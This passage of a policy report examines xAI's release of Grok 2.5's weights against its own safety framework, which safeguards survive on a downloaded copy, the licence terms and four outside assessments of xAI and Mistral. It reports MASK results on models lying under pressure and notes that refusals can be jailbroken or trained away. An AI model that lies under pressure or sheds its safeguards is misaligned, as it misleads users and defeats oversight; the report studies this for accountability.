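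The two passages in the June 2026 framework use the vocabulary of the EU Code. xAI promises mitigations that take account of "the model's release and distribution strategy", which is the closest any version comes to a rule on weights. This implies that when xAI offers a model for public download, it should count only the safeguards that still work on a downloaded copy, but xAI doesn't spell this out or give an example.

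xAI lists "downstream modifiers", meaning people or companies that adapt somebody else's model, among the sources that might alert it to an incident, alongside ordinary users and its own staff. The term could cover someone who retrains a downloaded Grok, but it could equally cover a business that adapts a hosted one, so it doesn't show that xAI had published weights in mind.

### Which safeguards still work on a downloaded copy

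Across the four versions, xAI lists seven main safeguards. Most of them depend on xAI running the model.

| Safeguard | What xAI does as host | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | Works until someone trains it away |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Missing, unless the new operator writes one |
| Input and output filters | Checks questions and answers on dangerous topics | Missing |
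| Tiered access | Reserves some functions for trusted users | Impossible, since everyone has the whole model |
| Account revocation | Cuts off people who misuse the model | There is no account to cut off |
| Shutdown | Switches off a dangerous system | Affects only xAI's own service |
| Weight security | Protects the file from thieves | No longer has a purpose |

Safety training is the only safeguard that comes with the weights. Grok 2.5 has probably had some, since xAI describes it on the Hugging Face repository as a "post-trained model", whereas the published Grok-1 was a raw base model. It is harder to judge how much safety training Grok 2.5 had. In its August policy, xAI wrote that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests" even without training data aimed at safety. Even if so, refusals that arise as a side effect of other training are a weak defence for a model that anyone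 can retrain.

xAI's February draft also listed "circuit breakers", changes to a model's internal workings that interrupt it when it starts to produce something hazardous. This safeguard would have come with the downloaded file. By August, xAI had dropped circuit breakers from the list and added system prompts. The change may not matter much for a hosted model, but for a downloadable one it replaces a safeguard inside the weights with one outside them. xAI had named circuit breakers only as a possibility, so Grok 2.5 may never have had them.

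Losing the filters matters most for biological and chemical weapons, where xAI had built the most protection and relied on the filters to block detailed help. For hacking, xAI relied on training the model and instructing it to refuse, and a downloaded copy keeps at least the training.

A missing system prompt can also change how honest a model is. In its August policy, xAI said it used the prompt to tell its models not to deceive users. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) added a prompt emphasising honesty to two older open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and honesty improved by 12.7% and 11.0%. Newer models may respond differently, but if a hosted Grok met the MASK limit by only a few points with its prompt in place, the weights alone might well fail.

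xAI's repairs in 2025 show how much it depends on tools outside the weights. Versions of Grok had posted antisemitic and conspiratorial replies that year, some of them under the name "MechaHitler". xAI apologised, published some of its internal prompts and urgently fixed its moderation, as Outlook Business reported. The faulty versions were probably newer than Grok 2.5, so the episode isn't evidence about that model. It does show that xAI's quickest remedies were prompts and moderation, and it can't apply either to a copy on someone else's machine.

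The emergency steps in the August policy have the same weakness. Once the weights were public, only notifying the police and reviewing the event afterwards would have any effect. xAI would also be less likely to learn of the danger in time. It monitors public use of Grok on X and says this helps it discover risks faster, but people who run their own copy don't need to post there.

### Was Grok 2.5 in scope?

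The August version of xAI's policy covered the weights, since it deals with "AI models such as Grok" and makes no exception for old or weak ones. If xAI had published the weights a week earlier, none of its policies would have covered them. The February draft applied only to models not yet in development, and xAI began training Grok 2 around February 2024, according to the dates it released in December 2025.

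It's less clear that the two numerical limits applied, because xAI calls them criteria for "system deployment" and could argue that it published a model without deploying a system. But xAI discusses the "type of release" in a section headed "Deployment Decisions", where it treats the choice of who gets a model, and in what form, as part of deploying it. This layout is better evidence of what xAI meant than the word "system", because xAI uses "model" and "system" loosely throughout the document.

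### What xAI published about the model's safety

The repository page links to the licence and gives instructions for running the model, which takes up about 500 GB in 42 files and requires eight graphics processors with more than 40 GB of memory each. The page gives no refusal rate, MASK score or results from tests of dangerous knowledge. The European Open Source AI Index, a database that tracks how much developers disclose about their models, lists the model card as providing "only usage information" and records no paper, datasheet or information about the training data.

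xAI had not strictly promised to publish such results. In the August policy it wrote that it "may" share them "upon new major releases", and a year-old model arguably isn't one. But without results, nobody outside the company can tell whether Grok 2.5 met the limits.

There is some outside evidence on the limit on lying. In a table by Ren and colleagues, Grok 2 had the highest rate of lying on MASK of the ten models, at 63%, well over xAI's limit. The only other model that would have exceeded the limit was DeepSeek-V3, at 53.5%.

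The gap is too large to be a sampling accident, since with 1,500 examples the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. The grading is a bigger source of doubt. Ren and colleagues used language models to judge whether each answer was a lie, and in a check of 150 examples these judgments matched human labels 86.4% of the time. If every mismatch were an honest answer graded as a lie, Grok 2's rate would fall to about 49%, just inside the limit. But errors presumably go in both directions, so the true rate was probably well above 50%.

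It's also uncertain whether the tested model was the one xAI released. Ren and colleagues call the model they tested "Grok 2", the name xAI uses for the published weights, but Musk calls those weights Grok 2.5. xAI may have updated the model between the test and the release. Even so, xAI should have known about the score. It cites the MASK paper in its August policy, and the paper was co-written by Dan Hendrycks, who spoke for xAI as its safety adviser when it signed the Seoul commitments.

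No comparable figure exists for the limit on restricted questions. There is reason to doubt that the bare model would have met it, because the limit suited a hosted system with filters trained to catch those topics, and the released file doesn't include the filters. xAI had built its own test for this, so it could have measured the unfiltered model.

Other people have since changed the model. By August 2026 the repository page listed seven fine-tuned versions, which had been trained further, and ten quantised versions, which need less memory, and it showed 7,813 downloads in the previous month. None of this shows that anyone removed the refusals, but it confirms that retraining was foreseeable.

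### What the licence restricts

Reports at the time disagreed about whether businesses could use Grok 2.5. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* called the licence "non-commercial". Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* (2025) described it as mostly non-commercial, with tight control over any commercial use. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, businesses could use the model if they followed xAI's guidelines.

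The Decoder's account of the original licence matches the version that xAI (2025) last updated on 4 November. In that version, research and non-commercial use are free, and commercial use is allowed if the company and its affiliates follow xAI's Acceptable Use Policy. Under that policy, they must obey the law, not harm people or property, "respect guardrails" and not mislead. xAI made the November update ten weeks after the release, so the original wording may have differed.

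The licence's strictest terms bar users from training, creating or improving any other large language model or general-purpose AI model with Grok's weights or outputs, though they may modify Grok itself. Dataconomy reported that the engineer Tim Kellogg described the licence as "custom with some anti-competitive terms", and the ban on training rivals fits that description. Elsewhere in the licence, however, xAI states that it imposes no restrictions on the use of outputs. This contradicts the ban, so a developer who wanted to train a model on Grok's answers would need legal advice on which clause applies.

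The terms on misuse are broader and vaguer. xAI forbids "illegal, unlawful, harmful, or abusive activities" and otherwise refers users to its Acceptable Use Policy. The licence doesn't mention weapons or hacking. It is also unclear whether users may train away the model's refusals. An instruction to respect guardrails suggests they may not, but xAI also gives them the right to modify the model.

xAI makes users responsible for "appropriate safety measures, including filters and human oversight". This is useful advice for a company putting Grok into a product, but it also confirms that xAI was supplying the model without the filters its own policy depended on.

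A user who breaks any of these terms immediately loses the licence and must delete every copy. As with Mistral's research licence, this penalty deters a law-abiding company far more than an anonymous wrongdoer, so the licence is much more effective at limiting competition than at limiting misuse.

### A breach or a gap?

The argument that xAI did nothing wrong is that Grok 2.5 was already outdated. By August 2025 it was well behind the best closed models, and Beebom named four Chinese families as the leading open models: Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. An attacker who wanted a capable model with no supervision had better choices. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier AI, and Grok 2.5 no longer qualified if a model's status is judged when its weights are released.

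This is a good argument about harm but a weaker defence under xAI's own policy, because neither the August nor the December version is limited to frontier models. xAI introduced that limit only in June 2026. The model's age is also irrelevant to the MASK limit, which concerns how often a model lies, not how capable it is. Inferring from age alone that a model knows nothing dangerous is risky too. In its February draft, xAI noted that by January 2025 the best language models scored 35.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, well above the average expert virologist. Grok 2.5 may have scored far lower, but xAI has published no result that would show whether it did.

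The opposing argument is that xAI set two conditions for deployment and, three days later, released a model without showing that it met either. The available evidence suggests that the model failed the condition on lying, and there is no evidence on whether it met the one on restricted questions.

xAI showed that same month that it could have handled this better. Its card for Grok Code Fast 1 at least disclosed a MASK score over the limit and gave reasons for the release that readers could examine. A similar card for Grok 2.5 would have taken little work, since MASK is public and xAI already had its own test for restricted questions. It could have argued there that better open models made the risk acceptable, and it would have had a reasonable case.

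"Gap" is therefore a fairer word than "breach". Calling the release a breach requires assuming that publishing weights counts as system deployment, that Ren and colleagues tested essentially the same model, and that xAI didn't privately rely on its exception for benefits. Each assumption is plausible, and the first is probably right, but xAI disclosed too little for anyone to confirm all of them.

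### What xAI would have to do before releasing Grok 3

Grok 3, whose weights Musk had promised for about February 2026, would come under the June 2026 framework. xAI promises to manage risk "throughout the entire model lifecycle", both before and after deployment, so if Grok 3 was a frontier model when it launched in February 2025, that promise should also cover the release of its weights. xAI might still argue that the model is too old to count, because the framework covers "frontier AI models, such as Grok" and doesn't define "frontier".

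The framework's release rule fits published weights better than the old limits on "system deployment" did. xAI describes its evaluations as "a precondition for release of our models for public use", and a file that anyone can download is plainly for public use. xAI also says it will proceed with "the making available on the market" of a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The EU AI Act's definition of that phrase includes supplying a model free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. The Act gives Grok 3 a grace period until August 2027, but xAI's framework does not.

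Before publishing Grok 3's weights, xAI would need to assess whether the model could help with weapons of mass destruction or offensive hacking, and whether it poses risks of loss of control or harmful manipulation. It would estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, then compare the result with its unpublished risk tiers, leaving a margin of safety. Because mitigations must suit the release strategy, xAI would have to test the model without its filters or system prompt.

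xAI should also test the model after retraining it to stop refusing harmful requests, though the framework doesn't explicitly require this. xAI's example of abuse is the jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. A risk estimate that covered only jailbreaks would leave out retraining, the most obvious way to misuse a downloaded model.

xAI would have to keep monitoring the model after the release. Some of the methods it describes would work for open weights, such as searching software repositories, public forums and known malware for signs of use. But xAI could do little about anything serious it found, so it would make sense to use a larger margin of safety than for a hosted model.

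xAI could do all of this without the public learning the results. The earlier versions had a section on public transparency, which listed test scores among the things that xAI might publish. The June framework has no such section, and xAI promises only that it will document its assessments. A model card with scores for the bare Grok 3, before and after an attempt to train away its refusals, would let outsiders check the decision.

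## How have outside observers judged the two companies?

Four groups have graded Mistral, xAI or both since the Paris deadline, and most of the grades are poor. But they measured different things, and none checked whether either company kept its Seoul commitments when it released a model's weights.

### Four assessments

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later found xAI had missed its own deadline, was the first to check whether companies had kept their Seoul commitments. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker of February 2025 covered the 16 original signatories, and the group concluded that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Mistral, Meta and xAI were among the ten, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The group gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and found the companies' risk thresholds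 vague and incomplete.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored what twelve published frameworks commit companies to do. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from the practices of high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

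Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models measures disclosure, not safety. It uses 100 indicators of whether a company has made particular facts about its model public, such as how it acquired the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the team contacted 23 companies and scored 13 for the December 2025 edition of its index.

The latest grades are in the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The institute sorted evidence on nine companies into 37 indicators, and seven experts in AI research and governance read it and gave letter grades in six areas. The institute then averaged the grades, counting an A+ as 4.3 and an F as zero.

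| Assessment | What it covered | Mistral | xAI | Treatment of a missing framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | Whether 16 signatories kept the Seoul promise | Fell short | Fell short | Counted as falling short |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | The content of 12 published frameworks | Not scored | Scored, within the range of 8% to 34% | Company left out |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Disclosure, out of 100 | 18 | 14 | No points for what a company hasn't disclosed |
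| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Safety practices in six areas | 0.33, an F, last of nine | 0.65, an F, seventh of nine | Company graded anyway |

The Midas Project's result still holds for Mistral but is out of date for xAI, which had only a draft framework in February 2025 and published a full one that August.

### What happens to a company with nothing to grade

A company that publishes a weak safety framework can get a low score, while one that publishes nothing may be left out of the ranking. In the SaferAI study, Cohere finished last with 8%, and Mistral, which had made the same promise but published no framework, doesn't appear. Someone who saw only the ranking would conclude that Cohere had done worst.

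The omission also makes the signatories look better as a group. METR's list had frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories in December 2025. If the other eight counted as zero, the median would be the average of the second- and third-lowest scores in the study, which can't be higher than 18% and is probably well below it. Stelling and colleagues hope that public scores will push companies to improve, since a bad score may hurt them with recruits and regulators, but companies left out of the table face none of that pressure.

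The Midas Project avoided this problem by starting from the list of signatories, so it included Mistral even though the company had published nothing. But its headline count is crude because it puts Mistral in the same group as xAI, which had at least published a draft.

According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their own models, and the Stanford team wrote the reports for the other six, including Mistral and xAI. The team gave no point for a fact it couldn't find. This method lets Stanford score companies that don't submit reports, but a zero can mean either that a company doesn't do something or that it does it privately.

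The Future of Life Institute admits to the same difficulty in telling poor transparency from poor practice. In its grading sheet on safety frameworks, Mistral's column contains the text of the Seoul commitments, marked as for reference only, instead of a framework. Mistral had promised in those commitments to write one. The reviewers gave Mistral an F in this area and xAI, which has published a policy, a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published frameworks either, each got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams.

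A missing framework also has little effect on the overall grade. If Mistral had earned xAI's D for its framework, its total would have risen from 0.33 to at most about 0.5, which is still an F but might have put it above DeepSeek's 0.47.

Mistral had no grade from the institute until 2026. The previous edition, available in December 2025, covered eight companies but not Mistral, as Cumming (2025) reported for the institute. xAI came fourth in that edition with a D. The institute now says it wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which is probably part of why it added Mistral.

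### Why the marks are low

xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh in seven months, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. Several things had changed. In January 2026 people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people on a huge scale. The Future of Life Institute cites researchers who estimated about three million such images in under two weeks, around 23,000 of which depicted children. xAI first blamed users and later announced technical restrictions, but investigators found that the standalone Grok app still produced such images. xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time. The institute had meanwhile added an indicator on serious incidents, so part of the fall comes from a broader test.

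The reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nobody has clear authority to stop a release when a model exceeds one. xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 supports that judgement, since the model's dishonesty rate was well above the company's own limit.

The D for xAI's framework is slightly harsh on the policy xAI had in force at the time. The grading sheet lists the August 2025 version, which xAI had replaced in December. According to the sheet, the framework doesn't mention audits, but the December version provides for internal ones. The grade may be generous to the current policy, since xAI removed its numerical limits on 30 June, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence.

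All twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored below 25% on risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state how probable and how severe a harm they would accept. xAI's August 2025 policy named a severity but described the probability only as "non-trivial", and xAI did not explain how its two numerical limits related to the chance of a disaster.

Mistral's transparency score fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Stanford had changed the criteria, and the average score also fell, from 58 to 40. Stricter criteria might explain the average drop, but Mistral's was about twice as large. xAI, which Stanford scored for the first time, tied with Midjourney for last place at 14, as AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports. Both scores overstate how far the companies fell short of the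 Seoul commitments, because many of the points are for disclosing training data and other resources, which the commitments don't require.

In the July 2026 index, Mistral got an F in five areas and a D- for sharing information. The reviewers thought its leaders were more dismissive of the risks of frontier AI than any other company's leaders. They also marked it down for poor results on safety tests. The table shows four of these results, which the Future of Life Institute took from Stanford and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

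| Test | What the figure shows | Mistral Large 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Average score on five safety tests, out of 1 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| AIR-Bench | Requests refused, out of 5,694 that break common AI rules | 40% | 77% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusals | Hazardous expert questions the model did not refuse | 100% | 43.9% |
| MASK | Questions on which the model lied under pressure | 58.6% | 48.3% |

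The sheet labels the virology figure a refusal rate but averages it with scores for which lower is better, so the figure presumably measures the share of questions that a model did *not* refuse. On that reading, Large 3 refused none. Most of its competitors did about as badly. DeepSeek's model also scored 100%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.5%.

Grok 4.3 was just within the 50% limit on lying that xAI's policy still set at the time, while Mistral's Large 3 would have exceeded it. xAI reported a much lower figure for Grok 4.20, but it used a modified version of the test, so the outside result better shows how its models compared with that limit.

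### Did publishing weights count?

Open release played little part in the scores, and it could count for or against a company. One Future of Life Institute indicator covers whether a company's safeguards can withstand attempts to train them away. The institute records that Mistral publishes the weights of its frontier models without such safeguards. Another indicator, on privacy, favours companies whose models people can run on their own machines. Both belong to the area called "current harms", and reviewers could weigh them as they liked, so it is impossible to tell whether publishing weights lowered Mistral's grade there, raised it or made no difference.

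xAI's entry on safeguards mentions the release of Grok-1 and omits Grok 2.5, so the one release that could have broken xAI's promise was missing from the evidence that the reviewers read.

A separate indicator on the Seoul commitments records only whether a company signed them and whether it published a framework. xAI passes and Mistral fails. The institute doesn't connect this entry with the one on weights, for example by asking what Mistral tested before it published Large 3.

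The other assessments addressed the question even less directly. Stanford scored Mistral Medium 3 and Grok 3, whose weights the companies had kept private. Publishing weights doesn't seem to earn many points, since people can download both IBM's Granite 3.3 and Meta's Llama 4, yet IBM scored 95 and Meta 31. The closest criteria in the SaferAI study concern information security, including measures against model theft. A company could do well on those by protecting a model's weights until it published them.

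The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence four months before the preview of Mistral Large 4, so the four assessments also leave out Mistral's most important release. The closest substitute is the test results for Large 3, which anyone can download. Large 3 refused 40% of harmful requests before any tampering, so a downloader would have few safeguards to remove. Large 4 is probably much better, judging by the refusal rate Mistral reports, but that figure comes from different tests.

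Grok 4.3's results can't be used to judge Grok 2.5. Grok 4.3 is a newer model that xAI hosts, and filters on xAI's servers may account for some of its refusals.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 2 December that leading models differ widely in how safely they behave as autonomous agents, and that open-weight models did worst. That finding covers open models as a group, and individual open models could differ widely. The European Open Source AI Index credits the Mistral 3 family, which includes Large 3, with filling a gap for strong European models and helping organisations keep control of their data. But it considers the release a disappointment because Mistral disclosed too little about it.

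The grades are therefore good evidence that Mistral has not published the framework it pledged, and fair evidence that xAI's was weak. They can't show whether either company assessed a particular model before publishing it, or whether that model's risk was acceptable. This limit applies even to hosted models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

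### The case against the grades

Neither company seems to have publicly answered any of the four assessments, and few people have published defences of either company against these grades. But there are reasonable objections to the grades.

One objection is that the graders undervalue openness. The Future of Life Institute's indicator for supporting outside safety research includes giving researchers access to models. Anyone can examine the weights of Large 3 without Mistral's permission, which is more access than researchers get to the best models of Anthropic or OpenAI. Yet Mistral got an F in the area that contains this indicator, and its supporters could fairly say that it deserved more credit there. But releasing weights doesn't fulfil the Seoul promise, which requires an assessment before release.

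A second objection is that companies lose marks if they think the institute's fears about advanced AI are exaggerated. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and one area covers existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. This matters more to xAI than to Mistral. Without the existential safety area, xAI's average could rise to about 0.78, a D-, while Mistral's would be 0.4 at most, still an F. The objection does not apply to the Stanford score or the Midas Project's finding, neither of which depends on a view about superintelligence.

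The third objection is that voluntary pledges shouldn't weigh as heavily on smaller developers. California's lawmakers accepted a version of this argument when they reserved the heaviest duties in SB 53 for developers with large revenues. The SaferAI criteria are demanding. Only Anthropic documents anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues themselves think low scores may be natural in such a young field. A firm of Mistral's size could reasonably reply that its safety work shouldn't have to meet the standards of a nuclear power station.

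That would be a good reason for a short framework or a low score on a long one, but a poor reason for having none. Mistral chose to sign a pledge that lets each company set its own thresholds, and Magic, a small coding start-up, has published a framework.
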